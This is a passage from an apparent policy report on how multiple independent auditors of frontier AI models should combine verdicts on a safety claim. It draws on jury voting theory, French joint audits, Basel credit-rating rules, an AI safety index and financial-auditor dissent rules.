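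A shared blind spot also weakens the case for unanimity. In the example, requiring all three approvals instead of two now lowers the false-pass rate by only 3 percentage points, but still rejects an extra 24 per cent of true claims. Unanimity is therefore worthwhile only if β is above 8.2, up from 2.53.

For the hospital, the main effect is that three approvals are much weaker evidence that the claim is true. Suppose it initially thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Three independent approvals would lower the chance that the claim is false to 1 per cent. With the shared blind spot, they lower it only to 12 per cent, not much below the 18 per cent after a single approval.

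Agreement can even be a bad sign. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show in *Too good to be true* that once there is a small chance that the whole process has failed, further unanimous evidence can reduce confidence in a conclusion. In the example, honest auditors wrongly reject a true claim one time in ten, so 22 of them would all approve a true claim only about 10 per cent of the time. Because of the blind spot, they would also all approve about 10 per cent of false claims. If all 22 approved, the hospital would therefore be back at its starting confidence of 50 per cent. Nobody will hire 22 auditors, but in this example even the third approval leaves the hospital very slightly less confident than it was after the second. A third auditor would still be useful, because the hospital would learn a great deal from a rejection.

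The obvious remedy is to choose auditors who use different methods. One could attack the model through its public interface, another examine its internals, and a third investigate how the developer ran its own tests. Each should question the developer's staff separately. Complete separation may have to wait for AAL-4, but two audit firms can already agree to use different test suites.

### When an auditor votes against its own evidence

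So far we have assumed that each auditor approves a claim if its own evidence is favourable and rejects it otherwise. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer challenged this assumption for juries in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). If a conviction requires unanimity, one juror's vote changes the result only when all the others vote to convict, so a juror who realises this should vote as if they had. If eleven other people think the defendant is guilty, that is strong evidence of guilt, perhaps stronger than the juror's own doubts. Jurors who all reason like this can convict a defendant several of them thought was innocent.

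The same logic applies to an auditor whose evidence is unfavourable when approval requires unanimity. Its rejection matters only if the other two auditors approve. If half of all claims are false, and the other two vote honestly, the chance that the claim is false in that situation is

(0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 28%

So the claim is probably true, even though the auditor's own evidence points against it. An auditor who thinks a false pass is no worse than a false alarm should approve the claim.

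The other auditors can reason in the same way, which makes their approvals less informative. In a Nash equilibrium, no auditor could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In this example, each auditor at equilibrium approves about 15 per cent of the claims on which its evidence is unfavourable, and the share of false claims that pass rises from 0.8 per cent to 3.4 per cent. With twelve auditors instead of three, each would approve 76 per cent of such claims because it would rely more on the others, and 7.7 per cent of false claims would pass.

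The temptation to vote against one's own evidence should be less of a problem for a small panel checking a dangerous model. In the three-auditor case, an auditor would accept a 28 per cent risk only if they thought a false pass was less than about 2.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. This is the same threshold as before, so three auditors are tempted only if a majority rule would be better by their own values anyway. An auditor who thinks a false pass is 99 times as harmful should reject the claim. With twelve auditors, however, a false pass would have to be almost two million times as harmful as a false alarm to remove the temptation.

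An auditor's own values may distort its verdict. A cyberattack would hurt the hospital, while the auditor might lose its client over a false alarm. If that makes the auditor treat approving a false claim and raising a false alarm as equally bad, it may talk itself into approving a claim it has good reason to doubt, by assuming that the other two auditors would have noticed a real problem.

But auditors sign their names, whereas jurors vote in private. An auditor that approves a false claim can lose its reputation even if its vote made no difference. The model leaves out this reason for an auditor to consider its own evidence. People may also want to be honest. According to Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), Feddersen was studying how ethically minded voters would affect such models.

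### What happens when they can talk

Real jurors also talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) argues that Feddersen and Pesendorfer's pessimism about unanimity depends on leaving out features of real trials. An earlier version (Coughlan 1997) adds two of these features separately.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model has no mistrials, so a jury that cannot agree to convict acquits the defendant. In many real trials the jury must also be unanimous to acquit, and a split jury leads to a mistrial and perhaps a new trial. One juror's vote can then matter whether the others all want to convict or all want to acquit, so the juror can no longer assume that the others saw evidence of guilt.

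The other change is to let jurors communicate in a limited way before the vote. If all the jurors would want the same verdict given the same information, none of them gains by misleading the rest. They can report what they think, work out together what the evidence implies, and all vote the same way. With either change, Coughlan finds general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

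Both ideas also apply to audits. A split panel could lead to more testing instead of an automatic rejection, as in the rule that brings in two more auditors. Three auditors who share their evidence could decide together how much risk is acceptable, so the formal voting rule would hardly matter.

Discussion before a vote works less well if the auditors want different things. An auditor who would accept a 5 per cent risk has a reason to play down bad news when talking to one who would accept only 1 per cent. Coughlan showed that in the standard model, jurors will not share everything honestly if they might still disagree afterwards. But in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) change the model to allow for how consistent the members' information is, and find that honest sharing is then possible despite a wide range of possible disagreements.

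Auditors can also avoid much of this conflict by agreeing on the criteria beforehand. If the claim is that the model solves at most 2 of 40 tasks, each auditor does not have to decide how much danger is acceptable. They can still disagree about whether the test was fair, but evidence can resolve that factual disagreement.

People vote strategically in laboratory experiments. For *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey put people into groups of three or six and had each group guess which of two jars was in use. Each person privately drew a ball whose colour pointed to the right jar 70 per cent of the time. One answer stood for conviction and required either a majority or a unanimous vote, depending on the rule being tested. Under unanimity, between 30 and 50 per cent of the people whose ball suggested "innocent" voted to convict. The theory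 of strategic voting predicts about 31 per cent for groups of three and 65 per cent for groups of six.

Yet the groups reached fewer wrong convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had argued. One likely reason is that people vote inconsistently, and under unanimity a single vote to acquit prevents a conviction. This suggests that requiring all auditors to agree can still prevent false passes when some defer to the others. But the participants knew the exact odds and had no client to please, so the results are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in auditing.

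### When majorities contradict themselves

A safety claim usually depends on several things at once. Suppose the claim about cyberattacks holds only if the tests were sound and the safeguards are adequate. Three auditors reach these conclusions:

| | Are the tests sound? | Are the safeguards adequate? | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | Yes | No | No |
| Auditor B | No | Yes | No |
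| Auditor C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each auditor is consistent, the majority accepts both parts of the claim and rejects the whole. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes the same problem in a court of three judges, who must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. The defendant loses if the judges vote on each question, but wins if they vote only on the final result.

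The problem can be worse when a safety claim depends on three conditions, because a majority of auditors can approve each condition even though all of them reject the claim. Suppose the tests must be sound, the safeguards must work, and the tested model must be the one on sale. Auditor A finds a fault only in the tests, Auditor B only in the safeguards, and Auditor C only in the match between the two models. Each condition then has two approvals, so the developer could truthfully announce that a majority of its auditors had confirmed every part of its safety case.

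List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers for the group if it accepts every combination of consistent individual opinions, gives each member equal weight and treats every question in the same way. A unanimity rule does not guarantee a complete set of answers. If all the auditors approve every part, they must all approve the whole, but on many questions they may reach no common answer.

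For a dangerous model, the auditors should vote on the whole claim and publish their answers on each part. If they vote only on the parts, every part can pass even though each auditor objects to one of them. In the last example, the three auditors found three separate faults, which should worry the hospital more than if they had all found the same one.

The number of signatures is also misleading when specialists divide up the work. Suppose three firms all sign, but one checks only the tests, another only the safeguards and the third only the match between models, so that only one firm has judged each part. If each firm has a 20 per cent chance of approving an inadequate part and a 90 per cent chance of approving a sound one, and only the safeguards are inadequate, the chance that all three approve is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16 per cent. A reader who assumed that all three had checked the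 safeguards might expect 0.8 per cent.

### Copying the first opinion

If all three auditors must agree, the developer can save money by having them work one after another and stopping at the first rejection. Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a hierarchy. If the auditors judge independently, it passes the same claims as three simultaneous audits, but a false claim needs only 1.24 audits on average instead of three.

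Unfortunately, the later auditors then know that the earlier ones approved. They may reasonably treat this as evidence, or they may find it easier to agree because they would face less blame for a mistake that others also made. If Auditors B and C each copy Auditor A's approval half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, the rate of false passes under unanimity rises from 0.8 to 7.2 per cent, although readers would still see three signatures.

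A simple protection is for the auditors to work at the same time and seal their verdicts:

1. Each auditor writes a verdict with its reasons and lodges it with an outside body, such as a regulator, before seeing any other auditor's draft.
2. The outside body opens all the verdicts together.
3. The auditors discuss their evidence, repeat disputed tests and may change their minds.
4. They publish both their original and their final verdicts, and explain any changes.

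This keeps the benefits of discussion without letting whoever speaks first decide the result. Publishing both verdicts also lets readers judge the discussion. It is reassuring if Auditor C withdraws an objection because the others showed that it had tested an outdated model, but if it gives no reason, the hospital should still give the original verdict some weight.

A developer that has read Auditor A's draft could undermine the sealed verdicts by telling Auditor B that Auditor A is satisfied. The auditors should therefore submit their verdicts before the developer sees any draft. Sealing does not prevent shared errors, however, because three auditors who use the same faulty test can all reach the same wrong answer.

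### Should better auditors count for more?

The standard rules give every auditor one vote, and Sah and Stiglitz assume that all members are equally able. If some auditors are better than others, the majority verdict can be unreliable. Suppose Auditor A approves 95 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones, while Auditors B and C each approve 70 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones. Suppose also that a claim is initially as likely to be false as true. If A rejects it and B and C approve it, the claim passes by majority vote despite an 86 per cent chance that it is false.

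Ideally, each verdict would be weighted by how much more often that auditor gives it for true claims than for false ones, but nobody knows these rates for AI auditors. A regulator could estimate them by giving auditors models with planted flaws, much like the hidden proficiency tests that Kalkar and colleagues propose. Until then, weights would mostly reflect reputation, and developers would lobby to give their favourite auditors more weight. It would be simpler to require approval from whichever auditor has the relevant expertise. For the cyberattack claim, a hacking specialist's rejection would block approval, and a biology specialist could not outvote it.

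Auditors may also have seen different data. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulates 20 auditors, each with a different sample of online comments, who check whether an AI model treats different groups equally when it classifies comments. When the samples differ a lot, some auditors reach the right verdict only by luck. Averaging their results doesn't solve this, because it gives all auditors equal weight even though some have seen far more of one group than others have. Pooling the underlying results works well if every auditor is honest, but the paper calls this "extremely fragile otherwise".

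Ignoring results that are far from the rest is a natural defence against dishonest auditors, but it can also exclude honest ones. In the simulation, honest auditors with unusual samples also looked like outliers, so ignoring them would discard the data that made the audit representative. The simulation was about fairness, and a safety audit is different in many ways. Still, the auditor who finds a dangerous ability will often be the only one who looked in the right place, so a rule that discounts lone findings would often discount that discovery.

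### Is one honest auditor enough?

At AAL-3, where several accredited auditors audit the same company for years, Brundage and colleagues assume that "at least one auditor is honest and competent". Whether one such auditor is enough to protect anyone depends on what that auditor can do.

Suppose honest auditors are as accurate as before, but some members of a panel of three always approve, perhaps because the developer has captured them. Or suppose one member always rejects, because it is too cautious or works for a competitor.

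| Panel of three | False claims that pass: unanimity | False claims that pass: majority | True claims that pass: unanimity | True claims that pass: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0.8% | 10.4% | 72.9% | 97.2% |
| One always approves | 4% | 36% | 81% | 99% |
| Two always approve | 20% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| One always rejects | 0% | 4% | 0% | 81% |

If two of three auditors always approve, the third can stop a false claim under a unanimity rule but not under majority rule. Even with unanimity, false claims pass 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent if all three auditors were honest and erred independently. Unanimity also lets one obstructive auditor block every true claim, so rejections need a review process outside the developer's control, such as requiring written reasons and having another team repeat the test.

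The honest auditor must also have a real veto. The rule offers no protection if the developer can end that auditor's contract and present the other two signatures as unanimous, or if the honest auditor is a subcontractor and only the lead auditor signs the report. AAL-3 includes one safeguard against this, an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. An outvoted auditor's objection would reach that body if the report included it.

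An auditor without a veto can still protect readers by publishing its verdict. A hospital that sees all three verdicts does not have to follow the panel's rule. If it believes all three auditors are honest, and started out thinking the claim was as likely to be false as true, two approvals and one rejection leave a 28 per cent chance that the claim is false. If it suspects that the two who approved would have approved anything, it should ignore them, and the rejection alone puts the chance at 89 per cent. In either case it would probably not connect the model to its network. Publishing every auditor's verdict therefore matters more to the hospital than the choice between unanimity and majority, although a law that blocks a model's release would still need a rule for combining the verdicts.

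Contracts can also take away this protection. If the developer can veto publication, as OpenAI partly could with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an honest auditor outvoted two to one may be unable to stop the attestation or warn the people relying on it.

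## How do joint audits, credit ratings and expert panels combine opinions?

In France, listed companies with subsidiaries must have two accounting firms audit their accounts and sign one report. Banks apply a fixed formula to decide which credit rating counts when rating agencies disagree about a borrower. Researchers have studied both arrangements for decades and found problems that the mathematics of voting doesn't account for, such as auditors who sign without doing much work and borrowers who buy an extra opinion only when it can help them. A newer example is a panel of experts that grades the leading AI developers twice a year.

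### How two French firms share one audit

In a joint audit, two or more independent firms examine the same accounts and take joint responsibility for one report. According to IFAC's *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, France is the largest economy to require this of all listed companies with consolidated accounts, which combine the accounts of a parent company and its subsidiaries.

*Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, by H3C, then the regulator of French auditors, describes how two firms share an audit. Each firm studies the company, assesses where its accounts are most likely to be wrong, and works out how large an error would matter to readers. The two then agree a plan and divide the detailed checks rather than each doing them all, so one might examine sales and stock while the other examines debts and tax. Each firm must be able to give an opinion on the accounts as a whole, including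 the parts it did not check, so it then reviews the other's work and records in its own files whether the other gathered enough evidence.

H3C (2012) lists tasks that the firms may not divide, such as assessing the risks and setting the threshold for a material error. The rest of the work should be split in a balanced way. H3C (2022) presumes that the split is balanced if neither firm has more than 60 per cent of the hours and fees, and unbalanced if one has more than 70 per cent. The firms must also consider the experience of each team, since junior staff can spend many hours on routine checks. Under CNCC's *NEP-100. Audit des comptes réalisé par plusieurs commissaires aux comptes*, the French standard for joint audits, the firms also change the split regularly, so if one overlooks a problem, the other may be checking that area a year or two later.

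Two auditors could share the work on the cyberattack claim in the same way. Both would assess how attackers might use the model. One would then test its hacking ability while the other tested the safeguards, and each would read the other's transcripts. This would cost less than two full audits but provide less protection than two independent verdicts. A reviewer can notice that the other team gave the model too little time, but will not find an attack that the other team never tried. It would be safer if both auditors tested the hacking ability and divided only the less critical work.

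### When joint auditors disagree

Article 28 of the European Union's Audit Directive (*Directive 2006/43/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2006) requires joint auditors to agree on the results and submit a joint report and opinion. If they cannot agree, each gives its own opinion in a separate paragraph of the same report and states the reason for the disagreement. Every firm signs the report, which could contain a clean opinion from one firm and an adverse opinion from another.

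When the two firms disagree, Article 28 keeps both opinions in the report and gives nobody a casting vote. This works for company accounts because investors can read both opinions and decide how much to worry. The hospital could do the same with two opinions on the cyberattack claim. A law that made release depend on the auditors' approval could cautiously treat a split report as a failure, which would require both firms to approve. Article 28 also doesn't help readers if the dissenting firm resigns before the report comes out.

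Subsidiaries' auditors seem to have no such right. Under the directive, the parent company's auditor is fully responsible for the report on the whole group and must review the work of the subsidiaries' auditors. Article 28 provides for a separate paragraph only when firms share the same audit. A specialist subcontractor under the FRONTIER Act would be in a similar position to a subsidiary's auditor. If lawmakers want readers to learn that the hacking specialist disagreed, they should make the specialist a joint auditor or extend the rule to subcontractors.

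The EU has extended the rule beyond accounts to sustainability reports, which cover matters such as a company's effect on the environment. Auditors who jointly check these reports must publish their disagreements in the same way. The EU adopted this rule before it had common standards for the checks; the European Commission has until July 2027 to issue them. AI lawmakers don't need to wait for settled testing standards either. Published disagreements would be especially useful while auditors are still working out what a good test looks like.

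### Denmark's "lunch auditors"

Denmark also introduced joint audits in the 1930s, but it never set a minimum share of the work for each firm. By the 1990s the work was often split very unevenly. According to H3C, Danes began to talk of "lunch auditors", who attended a few meetings, read the audit plan and the summary, and signed. Such cases were apparently not widespread. After a major scandal at a listed company, parliament voted in 2001 to end the joint audit requirement, and the change took effect in 2005. That year 68 per cent of listed companies chose a single auditor, and by 2019 the figure was 98 per cent.

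The companies' choice shows that they did not think a second auditor was worth the money. It is weaker evidence of whether investors were better off, because a company may prefer to have one fewer firm questioning it.

*Consequences of the abandonment of mandatory joint audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) compared joint and single audits of Danish listed companies outside the financial sector from 2002 to 2010. It measured audit quality by abnormal accruals, which are differences between a company's profit and the cash it brought in that the company's circumstances do not explain. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers have manipulated the accounts. Joint audits cost more than single audits, but the study found no significant difference in abnormal accruals. The extra cost shrank over time, and the four largest accounting firms gained market share after Denmark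 stopped requiring joint audits.

In *Who's Watching?*, Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander say that other studies of company records have not found joint audits to be better either. But the French regulator, H3C, thinks that its inspections have made the vast majority of French joint audits balanced and effective, and that the system strengthens confidence in company accounts. It also says that officials discussing joint audits in Britain and the Netherlands noted how few scandals seriously deficient audits have caused in France. However, H3C was judging a system that it ran, and the low number of scandals could have many other causes.

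The Danish result is better evidence, though not strong evidence against joint audits in general. Abnormal accruals are a crude measure and may not reveal a rare but enormous fraud. Denmark is also a small market, and some of its joint audits were joint in name only. The result does show that a second auditor can raise the fee without visibly improving quality.

One possible reason is free-riding, in which one firm relies on the other to do the work. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, use a mathematical model to show that free-riding can make the evidence from a big firm paired with a small one less precise than that from a single audit. Suppose, in a much simpler example than theirs, that an extra test costs $100,000 and would reduce expected damages by $160,000. A single auditor would run the test because it would save the whole $160,000.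 If two firms share the damages equally, whichever pays for the test saves itself only $80,000, so neither runs it.

This matters for AI because Brundage and colleagues suggest that large professional firms work with specialist evaluators, who are mostly small. The contract should therefore specify which firm will run each test, and the report should identify which firm did. Firms could also share the cost of extra tests in the same proportion as the damages. In the example, each firm would then pay $50,000 to save $80,000, so both would want the test.

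### The Basel rule for several ratings

Banks must hold capital, mainly their shareholders' money, to absorb losses on loans. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach*, part of the international standards that national regulators put into effect, gives each loan a risk weight. Riskier loans have higher weights and require more capital. In countries that allow banks to use credit ratings for this, a loan to a company has a weight of 50 per cent if the company is rated A, 75 per cent if it is rated BBB, 100 per cent if it is rated BB and 150 per cent if it is rated any lower.

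If only one agency has rated the loan, the bank uses that rating. If two agencies disagree, the bank must use the stricter rating, which carries the higher weight. If there are three or more ratings, the bank uses the stricter of the two most favourable.

Consider a loan of $100 million, and a bank that must hold capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted amount. One agency rates the borrower A and another rates it BB. The stricter rating counts, so the weight is 100 per cent and the bank needs $8 million. The borrower then obtains a third rating:

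| Third rating | Two most favourable weights | Weight that counts | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% and 100% | 100% | $8 million |
| A | 50% and 50% | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB | 50% and 75% | 75% | $6 million |
| BB or lower | 50% and 100% | 100% | $8 million |

The third rating can reduce the capital requirement but never increase it, whereas a second rating can increase it. With only the A rating, the bank would need $4 million, and the BB rating would double that. So a borrower with one good rating may prefer not to get a second, while a borrower with two conflicting ratings has good reason to get a third.

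For two or more ratings, this is a k-of-n rule in which *k* is always two. A loan gets a given weight or lower if at least two agencies' ratings support it, however many others disagree. This rule would be much too lenient for AI auditors. With the error rates used earlier, a false claim would pass 4 per cent of the time with two auditors but 26 per cent with five.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's rules prevent some abuses. A bank must choose its agencies and use their ratings consistently, and may not "cherry-pick" the most favourable rating for each loan. Agencies should disclose any client that provides 10 per cent or more of their annual revenue. But a borrower can still decide how many agencies to ask. As a general rule, banks also use only ratings that somebody requested, so an unrequested unfavourable rating may have no effect. Under an AI law that copied this rule, an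 evaluator's discovery of a dangerous ability in a public model would not count unless the developer had invited the evaluation.

The Basel standard requires a bank to assess a borrower's risk itself as well as use the borrower's credit rating. If the bank finds more risk than the rating implies, it must raise the risk weight by at least one step, but it may never lower the weight because it finds less. This rule would be well worth copying for AI models. A hospital or regulator could reject a model that the auditors had approved, but could not use its own tests to overrule their objections.

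### A third rating as a tiebreaker

Borrowers seem to respond to the incentive to get a third rating. *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) studied American corporate bonds from 2000 to 2008. Moody's and S&P rated almost all the large ones, and Fitch usually supplied the third rating. Most institutions used the lower of two ratings or the middle of three, which gives the same results as the Basel rule.

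The most important dividing line separated "investment grade" bonds from riskier "high yield" or junk bonds, because many pension funds and insurers may hold only a limited amount of junk. When Moody's and S&P put a bond on opposite sides of this line, it counted as junk unless Fitch rated it investment grade. Such bonds were about twice as likely as others to get a Fitch rating. The bond's official classification improved in about a quarter of all cases in which Fitch added a rating.

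Bongaerts and colleagues found that investors demanded an interest rate about 0.41 percentage points lower when Fitch broke the tie by rating a bond investment grade than when it rated the bond junk. That would save the borrower about $410,000 a year on $100 million of new borrowing. For bonds away from the line between investment grade and junk, a new Fitch rating made no significant difference to the interest rate.

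The third opinion also added little information. The researchers scored how well each agency's ratings predicted defaults over the following year, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. Moody's scored 77.9, S&P 76.5 and Fitch 71.8. Adding Fitch's ratings to Moody's or S&P's did not significantly improve the predictions. Fitch's ratings were more favourable on average.

Why borrowers wanted the third rating is less clear. Cantor and Packer's earlier study of 1994 ratings also found that third ratings were more favourable, but found no sign that borrowers sought them to cross a regulatory line. Bongaerts and colleagues used bond prices, which the earlier study did not. Borrowers chose whether to ask Fitch, so some other difference between them could explain part of the result. Still, it is hard to see why investors would care about Fitch's opinion only at the dividing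 line unless its main value was regulatory.

A developer whose two auditors disagreed would have the same incentive. If a third opinion could turn a failure into a pass but could not make the result worse, the developer would look for an auditor likely to approve, even one that nobody considered especially accurate. The rules would then encourage opinion shopping, which would work even if the developer disclosed every verdict.

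### Seven reviewers grade nine AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its edition of July 2026 grades nine companies on 37 indicators, which it groups into six domains such as risk assessment and governance. The institute, not the companies, chose the seven reviewers:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook;
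- David Krueger of the University of Montreal, a founding research director of AISI;
- Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal, who studies responsible AI development;
- Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who studies the reliability of AI;
- Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance;
- Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative;
- Sneha Revanur, founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

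The institute says it chose the panelists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They may well be independent of the companies, but some have campaigned about the dangers of AI, and a different panel might have been more generous. The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's views. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

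Each reviewer gave companies letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for A+ down to 0 for F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall score | Best domain | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
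| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | D- | F |

The index gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its results table. The C is probably right, since a C+ is worth 2.3 and every other company's grade matches its score rounded down.

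Averaging grades across domains lets an unrelated strength offset a serious weakness. Anthropic's best grade was for sharing information, and its worst was for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Publishing a chatbot's instructions does not make up for having no credible plan to control a much more powerful system. If each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. For a claim about one danger, such as cyberattacks, auditors should not average across unrelated subjects.

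Averaging also hides disagreement among reviewers. Two As and two Fs average to a C, just as four Cs do. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how far the reviewers differed, and its summary of their comments gives only hints. On risk assessment, two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the broadest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to automate AI research. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

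The order of companies with similar scores means little. If four reviewers graded a domain, one of them could have put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai by raising a single grade from D- to D. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies that fund research in their field. But the institute could publish the grades without the reviewers' names, which would show how much they disagreed and still give them some protection.

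The reviewers also worked from the same evidence sheets, which the institute's staff compiled mostly from public sources. Five companies answered a survey, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If a company published a false test result, all seven reviewers could believe it, and averaging their grades would not correct the error.

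The index is therefore useful for comparing what companies disclose and promise, but it is not an attestation that any of their models is safe. Its reviewers could not run the 40 hacking tasks or inspect the developer's records. A company may also get a poor grade only because it keeps good practices secret.

### A panel for the cyberattack claim

A regulator could combine parts of these arrangements. It would appoint three auditors before any started work. As in France, each would assess the risks for itself, and the three would divide the less critical checks. All three would test the model's hacking ability. The developer's safety claim would pass only if all three approved it, and the report would contain every verdict with its reasons, as Article 28 requires of joint auditors.

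The regulator might also want a tiebreaker, such as the rule described earlier that adds two auditors when exactly one of the three rejects a claim and requires both to approve. Like a third credit rating, the extra opinions could only help the developer, so the regulator should choose the extra auditors and bring them in automatically. With the same error rates as before, this rule passes 1.2 per cent of false claims if the new auditors are as accurate as the others. If the developer could pick two auditors who approve everything, the rule would pass 10.4 per cent, the same as a simple majority of the original three.

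Instead of a yes or no, auditors could also each recommend a general release, a release only to vetted users, or no release. Credit ratings are ordered in the same way, and taking the middle of three opinions avoids deciding how many points each step is worth. However, the middle opinion ignores a lone warning. For example, the middle of the grades C, C and F is a C, while their average is a D+. For a dangerous model, it would be safer to follow the strictest recommendation until the auditors had investigated the disagreement.

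Some advantages of the older systems will be hard to reproduce. Two accounting firms that disagree can argue about the same rules. A bank that underestimates the risk of one loan can often absorb the loss, but nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Rating agencies also have long records that others can check. The Basel standard calls for them to publish how often borrowers in each rating category defaulted, and researchers used thousands of ratings to find that Fitch's were the least accurate of the three. AI auditors have no comparable record, so a regulator cannot yet tell whether the one auditor who disagrees is the least accurate or the most accurate.

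## What happens when one auditor dissents or withdraws?

Suppose three firms are checking the claim about cyberattacks, and a hacking specialist at one of them gets the model to break into a test network in a new way. Several things could happen next:

- The specialist's lead auditor thinks the result is unimportant and approves the claim anyway.
- The lead auditor agrees with the specialist, so this firm rejects the claim while the other two approve it.
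- The firm resigns, or finishes its tests and declines to give a verdict.
- The firm believes the specialist but signs an approval, because it is afraid of losing the client.

A firm that approves a claim it does not believe is the hardest to detect, because its report looks the same as an honest approval. Financial auditors have rules for most of these situations, and AI auditors could adopt some of those rules.

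### Disagreements inside an audit firm

Under the version of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 1215* that takes effect on 15 December 2026, American audit teams must document any disagreement about their final conclusions on a significant matter, and how they settled it. A member who still disagrees should put that in writing. The team must also keep any significant evidence that contradicts its conclusions. It must assemble the file within 14 days of releasing the report, delete nothing after that, and keep the file for seven years.

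Before releasing the report, the lead auditor must also collect significant contradictory findings from the other firms on the audit. If AI audits had the same rule, the lead auditor would have to include a subcontractor's working attack in the file. If the auditor still gave a clean opinion, an inspector who later found the attack in the file would have good evidence that the auditor had been careless or dishonest. But the hospital would not see the file, and the inspector might open it only after somebody had used the model for a real attack.

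A second safeguard applies before the report comes out. Under PCAOB's *AS 1220*, a reviewer who did not lead either of the previous two audits examines the team's main judgements. The firm cannot let the client use the report until the reviewer approves it, so in effect the lead auditor and the reviewer must agree unanimously. A reviewer who refuses must record the reasons. But the reviewer can be from the same firm, and a firm that fears losing a client can put pressure on both of them. The reviewer must also know enough to have led the audit, which would be a difficult requirement in AI auditing because the field has so few experts.

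### When a company changes its auditor

An American public company that changes its auditor must announce it within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, a public filing. According to the *Financial Reporting Manual*, written by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the company must state whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor left. It must also describe any disagreement from about the last two years, settled or not, that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if the disagreement had not been resolved to the auditor's satisfaction.

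The company must ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account. If the auditor won't write one, the SEC expects the company to disclose that too.

*Financial Reporting* (2023) quotes a related rule about what auditors must tell a company's audit committee. The rule doesn't count a difference of opinion as a disagreement if it was based on incomplete facts and disappears once the auditor has the rest. Under a similar rule, a safety auditor who had tested an outdated model by mistake would have nothing to report, but would have to report a disagreement with the developer about whether one working attack amounts to "reliable help".

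Item 4.01 requires the company to make the disclosure, so the auditor doesn't have to break a confidentiality agreement to warn investors. The auditor's letter then makes it risky for the company to lie. The rule would be easy to copy for AI, but it currently covers only financial auditors, so a developer that dropped its safety auditor halfway through an unfavourable review would not have to announce it on Form 8-K.

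Auditors have a stronger duty if they find signs that a company has broken the law. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, sets out the steps:

1. The auditor tells management about a likely illegal act and makes sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
2. The auditor reports to the whole board if the act materially affects the accounts, management has not dealt with it properly, and this would probably force the auditor to change its report or resign.
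3. The company has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor must either resign or send its own report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor who resigns must send the report anyway.

An auditor therefore cannot avoid the problem by resigning quietly. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over what it writes in this report, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send it.

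Section 10A would rarely help a safety auditor, because a model that is useful to attackers may break no law and may not affect the developer's accounts. An AI version would need a different trigger, such as imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, would require IVOs to refer such risks to the Secretary of Commerce.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had warned that cold weather could cause the seals to fail. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall Space Flight Center, recounts that Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected calls for a delay.

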